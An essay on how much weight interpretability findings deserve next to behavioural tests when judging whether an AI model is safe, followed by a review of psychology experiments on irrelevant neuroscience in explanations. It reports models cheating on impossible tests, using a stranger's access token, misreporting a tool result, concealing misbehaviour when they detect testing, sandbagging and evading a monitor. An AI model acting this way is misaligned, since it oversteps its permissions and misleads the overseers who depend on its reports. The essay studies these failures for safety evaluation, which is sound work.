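# Overweighting Mechanistic Explanations When Judging AI Model Safety

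## Two kinds of evidence that an AI model is safe

People who judge whether an AI model is safe enough to release now see two kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence consists of measurements of what a model does, such as test scores, failure rates, the results of deliberate attacks and records of use. Internal evidence consists of findings, by any method, from the numbers inside the model. Most of it comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. The field's results often reach readers as pictures with words on them. These pictures may lead readers to overweight the evidence, which means changing their estimate of a model's risk by more than the evidence warrants.

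Suppose a company has built a model that keeps the books of small firms, and its head of product must decide whether to release it. She has two pages of evidence. On the first, testers report that in 14 of 2,000 simulated tasks the model told the client a payment had gone out when it had not. That is 0.7 per cent, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 1.2 per cent. The second page has a circuit diagram that researchers drew from one of the 14 failures, with arrows between boxes labelled "payment requested", "list almost complete" and "report success". According to the caption, the model was completing a familiar pattern and had no aim of deceiving anyone. She reads the failure rate, studies the diagram, feels that she understands what went wrong, and approves the release.

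Perhaps it was right for the diagram to make that difference, since a slip and a lie call for different remedies and the 0.7 per cent failure rate doesn't distinguish between them. But the diagram covers only one failure in fourteen, and she might have felt she understood the failure about as well if the diagram had been wrong.

### How testers produce behavioural evidence

The simplest behavioural test is a set of tasks and a count of failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes a test built from programming problems that are impossible to solve as given. The model can tell the user it has given up, or it can cheat with a workaround. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50 per cent of the problems and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on 55 per cent. When the testers added an instruction not to cheat, the figures fell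 to 23 and 35 per cent.

Scenarios can be much more open than this. In Anthropic's automated audit, one model tests another. Researchers write several hundred short descriptions of worrying situations, and the auditing model turns each into a conversation. It writes the standing instructions, plays the user, makes up tool results, and can rewind and try another approach. Running about 770 descriptions three times each gave roughly 2,400 investigations per model. Another model then grades every transcript for traits such as deceiving the user, and Anthropic reports the averages.

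Anthropic points out that an average like this hides how severe and how frequent the failures are. A model that gave detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time might get a similar middling score to one that always helped to ruin a friend's birthday party. The audit's sample of around 100,000 queries is also small compared with real use. A model with no failures in that sample could still have a true failure rate of about one in 33,000, or about thirty failures a day at a million queries a day.

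Red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose, tests whether a failure is possible and by what route. In a small pilot, Anthropic let its auditing model give Opus 4.6 a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs, and in one case Opus 4.6 filled a spreadsheet with instructions for making mustard gas. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows testers where to look. Records of use add cases that no tester thought of. During internal trials, an employee asked Opus 4.6 to submit a code change on GitHub. Opus 4.6 had no GitHub login, so it searched for an access token, found one that belonged to somebody else, and used it.

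Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens all these methods, and the problem grows as models improve. It is one of the main reasons developers have begun to study models' internal workings.

### How researchers produce internal evidence

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. The last list gives the probabilities of the next word. The model's weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that turn one list into the next. Researchers with access to a model can read all its activations and weights, but these numbers come without labels explaining what they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai, et al., 2025) describes the work of explaining them as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the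 proposal.

Single artificial neurons make poor parts, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning directions or units in the activations that they can link to a concept. The most popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation list *x* as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

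*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is the strength of that direction on this input. Training reduces the error of the copy and penalises large totals of *f*, so nearly all the strengths are zero. The copy loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers put a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4, and its performance at predicting text dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

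To find out what a direction stands for, researchers collect the passages in which it is strongest and the words whose probability it raises, and then name it. That collection is called a feature visualisation (in models that process images, it may be a picture). For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian when someone wrote in plain English that they were awake at three in the morning, with their mother asleep in the next room and a glass of vodka to hand. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that raised the probability of words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", and it became active at the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka. The name "Russia" is the researchers' summary of the examples they collected, and every label in a circuit diagram is a summary of this kind.

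A circuit diagram shows how such parts combine to produce a behaviour. In one of Anthropic's audits, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. The researchers suspected a lie because a first look had turned up features linked to deception. They then computed an attribution graph, a circuit diagram that traces which features pushed which others towards a given output. It showed two competing routes. One ran from the tool's result through a feature labelled "ends in 92". The stronger one ran through "ends in 91", from an answer the model had computed while processing the question, before it called the tool. Anthropic concluded that the false report came from this earlier computation and not from an intention to deceive, though features for deception did become active just after the model produced the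 number.

Probes are simpler. Researchers might record a model's activations on a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, then train a classifier, often just a weighted sum, to tell the two sets apart. They can then run it on new sentences. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations rather than causes, because the activations may contain information about a sentence's truth that the model never uses.

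In steering, researchers test causes directly by adding or removing a direction in the model's activations and seeing how behaviour changes. Anthropic recorded Opus 4.6's activations on one sentence about an AI in a test and another about an AI in ordinary conversation, subtracted one set from the other, and weakened the resulting direction during the automated audit. Misaligned behaviour, which covers many kinds of harmful conduct, rose moderately. Control directions, made from pairs of sentences about trains, had much smaller effects.

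Behavioural evidence comes from what a model produces and internal evidence from what happens inside it, and either can be a number or a narrative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a numerical example of internal evidence from the later model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores the readouts from 1 to 10; 43 per cent of transcripts got 6 or more for evaluation awareness. When Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business for the testing firm Andon Labs, it wrote several paragraphs of reasoning about whether to skip a promised refund of $3.50, which is behavioural evidence in narrative form. A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour in terms of the internal parts and steps that produce it, so a probe's score alone is internal evidence but not an explanation.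 An experiment that compares a bare failure rate with a labelled diagram changes both the source and the form of the evidence, so it cannot show which of them influenced the reader.

### Who reads the evidence, and how far they can check it

Executives have the widest access. At Anthropic, technical teams wrote a report on Opus 4.6's dangerous capabilities, a separate internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safety standard applied. Executives can have any test rerun, but they presumably depend on the people who drew an attribution graph to judge whether it is sound. Their decisions also rest in good part on judgement. Anthropic could rule out a dangerous level of skill at AI research from test scores alone if the scores fell below certain thresholds. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those thresholds, so the company relied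 mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later system card, calls such ratings "a function of vibes" but grants that the decisions are mostly good.

Outside evaluators get less access to a model than its developer has, and less time with it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. It found no sabotage of safety research but warned that a model might sabotage it extremely rarely, or only outside tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received two versions in late January 2026, saw that the model often remarked on being tested, and declined to give a formal assessment. Preparing material for outside evaluators can still improve a developer's own work. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which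 its models had broken into real companies' systems, it missed a set of transcripts. Staff found that set while assembling transcripts to share with METR, another outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident.

Regulators work largely from documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A regulator that reads such a framework but has no testers of its own is judging the developer's account.

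The public can repeat part of the behavioural work, because Anthropic has released an open-source version of its audit, with fewer scenarios, that anyone can run on models from many developers. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public service does not offer. OpenAI's and Google's cards have similar limits. Readers are least able to check internal evidence, which is also the kind that comes with explanations. Redrawing an attribution graph requires the model's weights, which Anthropic does not publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its fullest argument about hidden misalignment, is public only in redacted form.

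### Satisfaction, belief and decision

The diagram may influence the head of product in several ways. She may find the explanation satisfying because it makes the failure feel understandable. She may believe its conclusion and lower her estimate of the risk. And she may release a model that she would otherwise have held back. Researchers measure satisfaction with a rating scale, belief by comparing estimates made before and after seeing the explanation, and decisions by offering a choice between options.

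The diagram can change her satisfaction, her belief or her decision without changing the others. Suppose she would hold the release if she put the chance of a serious hidden fault above 5 per cent, and after the first page she puts it at 8. The diagram might please her but leave her estimate at 8. It might lower the estimate to 6, which changes her belief but not her decision to hold the release. If it lowered the estimate to 4, she would sign. She might also sign at 8 because she can show the diagram to the board. Anthropic itself has changed a stated belief without changing its decision. After the break-ins, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" in the Fable 5.1 card, and still released the model.

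Overweighting an explanation means changing one's beliefs more than the evidence supports. Enjoying an explanation doesn't count, and neither does a large change of mind backed by strong enough evidence. Overweighting can also cause too much alarm. In the 491 case, a reader who saw the deception features but not the attribution graph might well have thought Opus 4.6 more dangerous than the whole record suggests.

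Psychology gives some reason to suspect that people generally overweight mechanistic explanations. In experiments, people rate an explanation more highly when it includes logically irrelevant neuroscience, a result known as the seductive allure effect. How far this applies to AI safety is an open question. The experiments concern brains and use neuroscience that is irrelevant by design, whereas a circuit diagram comes from the model being judged and may give the reader accurate information about it. Researchers can also test an internal finding by altering the model's internals and running it again, which can justify more trust in the finding than irrelevant neuroscience deserves. In addition, the experiments usually measure how satisfying people find an explanation, and greater satisfaction need not change their estimate of risk or their choices.

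Few participants in these experiments have made safety decisions for a living, and expertise could help or hurt their judgment. An engineer may spot a weak diagram at once, or may trust it because she knows and likes the method. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows circuit diagrams to people who are making a safety decision.

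## How much weight evidence from inside a model deserves

Whether the head of product gave the circuit diagram too much weight depends on how much it deserved. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives, supplies a benchmark. It is simplest in terms of odds. A 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and a new finding changes the odds by multiplication:

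odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds that the model is unsafe unchanged, a ratio of 0.5 halves them, and a ratio of 3 triples them. Two people can start from very different odds and still agree on the ratio.

We can measure how much a finding changed a reader's judgment by asking her, before and after she sees it, how likely the model is to be deceptive, converting both answers to odds, and dividing the later odds by the earlier ones. She has overweighted the finding if she moved in the right direction but this ratio is further from 1 than the evidence supports.

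### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being deceptive, meaning that it hides aims its developer would reject. Otherwise it is honest and has no such aims. Testers run it through 300 scenarios and see no failures. Assume that an honest model never fails these scenarios and that a deceptive one has a 1 per cent chance of failing each. A deceptive model would then pass all 300 with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.05, and the chance that the model is deceptive drops to about 0.5 per cent.

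*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that testers need about ln(20)/*r* independent scenarios for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate *r*. That is about 300 scenarios at a rate of 1 per cent and 3,000 at 0.1 per cent. If the 300 were ten rewordings each of 30 situations, and the model treated all rewordings alike, the likelihood ratio would be 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, and the chance of deception would fall only to 7.6 per cent.

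Now suppose a deceptive model has a 50 per cent chance of concealing itself throughout testing. It is certain to pass if it conceals itself and has a 0.05 probability of passing if it doesn't, so the ratio is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.52. The same clean record now leaves a 5.5 per cent chance of deception.

Researchers could also run a detector on the model's activations. Suppose the detector gives no alarm for 40 per cent of deceptive models and 80 per cent of honest ones. If it gives no alarm for this model, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5, and that result alone lowers the estimated probability of deception from 10 to 5.3 per cent. A reader who used a ratio of 0.05 would get about 0.5 per cent, a tenfold error. To justify that ratio, the detector would have to miss only 4 per cent of deceptive models.

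The error is of much the same size wherever the reader starts:

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clean scenarios, no concealment | 0.05 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 300 clean scenarios, half of deceptive models conceal themselves | 0.52 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 18% |
| Silent detector | 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 18% |
| Silent detector, as the overconfident reader takes it | 0.05 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

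If the detector fires, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3, and the estimate rises from 10 to 25 per cent. The detector fires on 24 per cent of models and stays silent on 76 per cent, and the average of the two resulting estimates, weighted by those shares, is the original 10 per cent. So before running the detector, nobody can expect it to make the model look safer on average.

Multiplying the evidence from the clean record by the evidence from the detector, which did not flag the model, lowers the estimate to 2.8 per cent. This is right only if the detector also misses 40 per cent of the deceptive models that passed the tests, and about 95 per cent of those are models that conceal themselves. If these are harder to detect, and the detector misses 80 per cent of them, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the estimate stays near 5.5 per cent.

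### Why good behaviour in tests cannot rule out a model that hides

Running more tests hardly helps against concealment. After *n* clean scenarios the ratio is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ. The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays at 0.5, so the estimate can't fall below 5.3 per cent. Three hundred scenarios bring it to 5.5 per cent, and a million more would lower it by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

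Srivastava proves a general version for a model with an internal switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. While the switch is off, the model's outputs match those of a safe model exactly. If no trigger can turn up in testing, both models produce any given test record with the same probability, so the ratio is 1 and the testers have learned nothing about the switch. When triggers are rare in testing but common in use, Srivastava's formula gives a minimum error for any estimate of the risk. Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and a fifth of real ones, and the model always fails on them. After 300 tests, the average error for at least one of the two models will be nearly 5 percentage points or more, whatever method the testers use.

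A model can behave well in testing and badly in use without scheming. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose developer tested it in hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it always snows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models: people have got around safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Testers can close gaps like these by widening the tests. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because a model may behave badly whenever it detects no signs of a test, and any test may carry such signs.

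Models can pick up signs that they are being tested. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Other researchers have prompted or trained models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities but not in other tests.

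A model can recognise a test and still behave as it always would, so concealment also requires a motive. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats that motive as part of a game in which the model can comply, defect or pretend. Pretending means serving its own aims as far as it can with no risk of detection. The evaluator sees only whether the model defected. A misaligned model does better by pretending than by complying, so it never simply complies, and seeing no defection rules out only the models that would have chosen to defect openly. Real pretence would carry some risk of detection, so the game gives the worst case. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reaches the same limit without the game. As long as a test contains clues that it is a test, two models can behave identically under evaluation and differently afterwards.

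### What internal evidence could add

A model that behaves well only in tests must detect, somewhere in its activations, whether it is being tested. An honest model may detect this too, but it won't use that information to decide whether to misbehave. Two models with identical outputs can therefore differ internally, and researchers who read the activations may be able to tell them apart.

Internal evidence can also make behavioural tests more informative. Anthropic's researchers weakened the direction linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and reran their audit. If a step like this cut the chance of concealment from 50 to 20 per cent without otherwise changing the model, 300 clean scenarios would have a ratio of 0.24. The estimate would then fall from 10 to 2.6 per cent, about as low as the tests and the detector together would bring it. This depends on the researchers having found the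 right direction. One check is to compare what can be read from a model's activations with what the model reports. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) does this with 400 items, half from tests and half from deployment. It uses the same items to read the activations and to ask the model which kind each one is, so a difference between the two results can't come from the choice of items.

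When a deception detector flags nothing, researchers can't tell how strongly that counts as evidence of honesty unless they know how often the detector misses deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can't currently measure this, because they have too few examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. They discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The model might be planning to fool the monitor, or it might have learned the habit without any plan. Unless researchers know which, they can't tell whether a detector that flags nothing is right about this case.

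In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build better examples at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models to hold a secret belief and kept only cases where the belief showed in the model's written reasoning. One model believed the user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, and denied knowing her gender when she asked. On these models, every detector that didn't read the written reasoning did far worse than on models prompted to lie, and the best of those detectors was somewhat weaker than the one in the worked example.

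Even these tests may overstate how well the detectors work. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model secretly believes something is a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build examples only from lies that are detectable in some setting. A capable model that recognizes it is being tested might also make its lies easy to spot, then tell subtler ones later, which would distort the error rates on which internal evidence depends.

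The detector is still useful when its miss rate is uncertain. If the rate is equally likely to be 10 or 70 per cent, the chance that the detector stays silent on a deceptive model is the average, 40 per cent, and the ratio is still 0.5. A reader who assumes the optimistic 10 per cent gets a ratio of 0.125 and an estimate of 1.4 per cent, which overweights the silence even though her arithmetic is correct.

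Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as a 95 per cent probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They think the strong hope is well out of reach. But how hard it is to support such a claim depends a good deal on the prior probability that the model does believe it has the goal. If that probability is 10 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 0.47 is enough, and the detector in the example only just falls short. If it is 50 per cent, the ratio has to be as low as 0.05.

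### Limiting the legal weight of behavioural evidence

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but accept test results that can't establish this. They want the law to recognise that limit. They think behavioural tests can settle claims about bias, robustness or the presence of an ability, but not claims that a property is absent, because a model that hides the property produces the same test results as a model without it. They listed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks and looked closely at seven. In none of the seven could outside evaluators routinely get all the access that its claims assumed. The ratings rest partly on Seth and Sankarapu's own judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal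 text.

The worked example supports giving clean tests some weight, up to a limit. Clean tests roughly halve the odds of deception because they rule out most of the deceptive models that don't conceal themselves. With enough tests, the ratio of the new odds to the old approaches the probability that a deceptive model conceals itself, so a regulator could ask a developer to state and defend that probability.

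Seth and Sankarapu propose adding internal evidence to the access that developers already give outside evaluators. For each claim, the developer would supply a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and an activation-patching result, which shows how the behaviour changes when researchers alter particular components. An outside verifier would repeat all three on secure hardware and publish the results, including any failures. Seth and Sankarapu concede that this might replace one kind of weak assurance with another that looks more scientific, but argue that agreement between separate methods guards against this. How well it does so depends on whether the methods' errors are independent. If they are, three findings with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 each would lower the estimate from 10 to 1.4 per cent. If all three relied on the same mislabelled feature, they would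 count as one finding, and the estimate would fall only to 5.3 per cent.

Another difficulty is the probe's pass mark, a score of 0.95 for how well it ranks deceptive answers above honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu base this mark on a published probe that reportedly caught at least 95 per cent of deceptive answers with 1 per cent false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how that probe's developers had set its alarm threshold. Once they corrected it, the catch rate on one set of answers fell from 96 to 73 per cent. If those rates held for whole models, a probe that raised no alarm would lower the estimated chance that a model is deceptive from 10 to 2.9 per cent, rather than to the 0.4 per cent implied by the original figure. The ranking score doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe could pass and still miss about a quarter of deceptive answers.

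The trial also covers only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test cases, such as Seth and Sankarapu's example of refusing to help with biological weapons. Testers can observe refusals, so the trial wouldn't yet cover the hidden objectives that prompted it. Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives from behaviour alone, or if internal evidence did no better in trials than well-designed behavioural tests. If the trials fail, they would want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

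### Whether mechanism should decide deployment

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators and developers risk asking too much of evidence from inside a model. They accept that such evidence can matter to a decision to deploy, but they call making it the deciding condition the "open-box fallacy".

One argument is that a model's abilities vary sharply between similar tasks, so permission should cover a particular use and not the model as a whole. In a field experiment, consultants using AI did better on many tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on one that lay beyond the AI's abilities. A wiring diagram of the model wouldn't show a hospital or a bank where that boundary lies. Another argument is based on a comparison with surgeons. Hospitals and licensing bodies let surgeons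 operate without a theory of how they think, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, liability and the power to stop them.

They would require six things of any deployment: a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a right of appeal and a way to withdraw permission. If any were missing, the deployment would not go ahead. This would be a demanding standard, judging by a 2024 review they cite by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices with US approval had documents describing a forward-looking study after release.

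Their proposal affects the decision more than the estimate of risk. If release brings a benefit *B* when the model is honest and a harm *H* when it is deceptive, release makes sense when the chance of deception is below *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*). A head of product who won't release a model with more than a 5 per cent chance of deception is treating the harm as 19 times the benefit. If monitoring and a quick way to withdraw the model halved the harm, her limit would rise to about 9.5 per cent, and she could release a model with a 5.5 per cent chance of deception without any new evidence about its internals.

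But monitoring reduces harm only if someone notices the first failures and can recover from them. A hospital can learn about a bad surgeon from what happens to her patients, but a model that waited for an occasion when failure was both serious and irreversible could meet all six requirements until it acted. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct signal of deceptive objectives, and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable one. They play this down by citing a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well a model's internals registered a hazard and how well its outputs dealt with it. The gap is a good reason not to assume that researchers can repair what they can detect. It is weak evidence against using internals to judge whether a model is deceptive, because that judgment depends on detection.

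### When an interpretation counts as an evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an account of a model's internals can itself be a test of the model, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The paper rates four common families of methods against these standards and judges that none meets all three. It rates probes as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive, and attention maps, which show the parts of the input a model draws on, as meeting none of the standards.

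The likelihood ratio shows why each standard matters. An explanation that would fit any result has a ratio of 1. A finding that changes from one run to the next could easily have come from noise, which also pulls its ratio towards 1. Prediction matters because rival explanations often fit the same data equally well. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model that has to choose a gender for the word "doctor" in Spanish, and a neuron that pushes it towards the masculine. If every doctor in the data is a man, the data can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Researchers need sentences about female doctors, or about men who aren't doctors, to tell which.

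The same approach would improve the head of product's evidence. The caption on her diagram attributes the false payment reports to pattern completion at the end of a nearly finished list. If that is right, the failures should disappear when the payment comes first on the list. If the model is lying about failed payments, moving them should make no difference, and at the old rate of 0.7 per cent it would complete 400 such tasks without a failure only about 6 per cent of the time. A clean run of 400 would be evidence against lying, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.06. Most of that evidence would come from a behavioural test, but the researchers might not have known to run it without the diagram.

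This works because testers can see her model's failures. A model that hides its misbehaviour throughout testing gives them no failures to shift, so a prediction about it has to concern the effect of an intervention. For example, researchers might predict that misbehaviour will appear once they weaken the features that detect a test. If the model still behaves well, that is evidence of safety only if they also have evidence that the intervention would have exposed a model that was hiding.

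## Experiments that add irrelevant neuroscience to explanations

To show that a reader has overweighted a finding, a researcher has to know how much weight it deserves, and nobody knows this precisely for a circuit diagram. Psychologists have avoided the problem by giving people information that deserves no weight. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008), which gave the seductive allure effect its name, added irrelevant statements about the brain to explanations of human behaviour and asked people how satisfying the explanations were. Anyone who found an explanation more satisfying because of the addition had made a mistake, whatever rating the explanation deserved.

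### The original experiments

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues assembled 18 findings from psychology and wrote four explanations of each. Two were good, usually the ones the original researchers had given. The other two were circular and only restated the finding. One good and one circular version also contained neuroscience.

One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge". Researchers gave people a list of facts that about half the population knew, then asked which ones they knew and what percentage of other people would know each one. Somebody who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80 per cent of others knew it too. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they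 know themselves. The neuroscience version of each began by claiming that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". This is the lightly edited wording that Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) used in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*.

The claim about the frontal lobe fits the good explanation and the circular one equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer either. It also adds little, since most readers would already expect some part of the brain to be involved. Much of the added neuroscience in the study only renamed what the description had already covered. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) gives the example of replacing "how people process faces" with a phrase about the brain's fusiform face area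 responding to faces. Neuroscientists confirmed that the additions didn't explain why anything happened.

People rated each explanation from −3, very unsatisfying, to +3, very satisfying. Each of the 81 novices in the first group read both good and circular explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without it. Circular explanations averaged −0.73 without neuroscience and 0.16 with it, while good explanations averaged about 0.9 with or without it. Adding neuroscience therefore closed more than half of the gap in ratings between good and circular explanations.

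The second group, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course, also preferred the versions with neuroscience, and a semester of teaching did not change this preference. The third group, 48 neuroscience experts, rated good explanations lower when neuroscience was present, with the average falling from 0.41 to −0.22. Their ratings of circular explanations hardly changed.

### Why irrelevant neuroscience pleases readers

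The cause of the effect matters for AI because different causes predict different reactions to a circuit diagram. If readers like long explanations, a long caption should appeal to them as much as a diagram. If they are surprised to learn that thoughts have a physical basis, a diagram of a language model should not appeal to them more, since they already know that a program's behaviour comes from its computations. If they like any explanation in terms of smaller parts, a circuit diagram should appeal to them strongly.

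In the 2008 materials, the versions with neuroscience were always longer. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) wrote long and short versions of every explanation for four of the 18 findings, with and without neuroscience. Long explanations scored 0.34 on average and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience scored 0.34 and those without it 0.11. The two effects were independent, so length doesn't account for the appeal of neuroscience.

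Technical vocabulary doesn't explain the effect either. In another of their experiments, some people read about "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe" while others read only plain terms like "brain scans". Both groups gave higher ratings than people who had read no neuroscience, and the technical terms raised ratings no more than the plain ones did.

Weisberg and colleagues also asked about 260 people to choose between a good and a circular explanation, or call them equal. People picked the good one in 63.5 per cent of trials when neither contained neuroscience, in 72 per cent when both did, and in 51.7 per cent when only the circular one did. Most of the drop came from undergraduates. Workers recruited online made about the same choices whether neuroscience appeared in only the circular explanation or in neither.

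Participants also wrote down their reasons. Most of those who mentioned the brain counted it in an explanation's favour, and one wrote that brain scans "seem more accurate". A minority recognised that the neuroscience was irrelevant, including an undergraduate who objected that naming the frontal lobe only "states where the processing is occurring".

The effect also seems to depend on how closely the writer ties the neuroscience to the explanation. In one of the four items, on a lapse of attention called the attentional blink, the neuroscience was in a separate sentence, and its effect on ratings was weak in one experiment and absent in another. The effect was stronger where the wording made the brain a cause, as in a statement that the parietal lobe "governed" babies' expectations. With only four items, the evidence is only suggestive, but it is relevant to circuit diagrams, whose arrows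 show one part causing the next.

Another possible explanation is the prestige of neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested this on 385 students in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*. They replaced the neuroscience with equally superfluous material from social science or other hard sciences, and measured how much the students admired each science. Admiration didn't account for the results, and neuroscience had an appeal that the other material lacked. The researchers suggest that people regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental. If so, the closest equivalent in AI is a belief that a model's internals are the best explanation of anything it does. That belief is more defensible than it sounds, but it would lead a reader to welcome any internal detail, including irrelevant detail.

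Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor proposed a more general cause in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, the conference version of a study published in full in 2016. They suspected that people like reductive explanations, which explain something in terms of smaller parts or a more fundamental science. They ranked six sciences from social science at the top, down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry, to physics. They wrote good and bad explanations for 24 findings, and made a reductive version of each by adding irrelevant material from the science one step down. For example, male anole lizards bob their heads at other males as well as at females. The good explanation is that they are defending territory. The reductive versions of both the good and bad explanations added that aggressive behaviour goes with high levels of testosterone.

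The 259 participants rated explanations with added reductive information an average of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those without it. The increase was clearest when neuroscience was added to psychology explanations. Ratings also rose for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, but the increase was only marginally significant. In social science, explanations with added psychology scored lower (0.90) than those without it (1.13). The participants also rated neuroscience as more rigorous, difficult and prestigious than physics. A preference for reductive explanations therefore accounts for part of the effect, and neuroscience has some additional appeal.

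In the 2018 study, 82 people chose which research methods would help answer questions from five sciences. They mostly chose methods from the question's own science or the one just below it, so their preference for reduction was limited. Readers may likewise prefer a diagram of features, one level below a model's behaviour, to an account of its individual weights.

The evidence that people generally prefer reductive explanations has since weakened. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* that three preregistered online experiments failed to reproduce the effect, even though some of the materials were identical to the originals. Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) had earlier presented three such tests at a conference as *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes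 on Credibility*. They found no difference between politicised and neutral topics, or between conservative and liberal participants. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists another failure, a student project, in its entry for *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. The project is weaker evidence because its participants also didn't reliably prefer good explanations to bad ones, and an experiment that can't detect that large a difference is unlikely to detect a small one.

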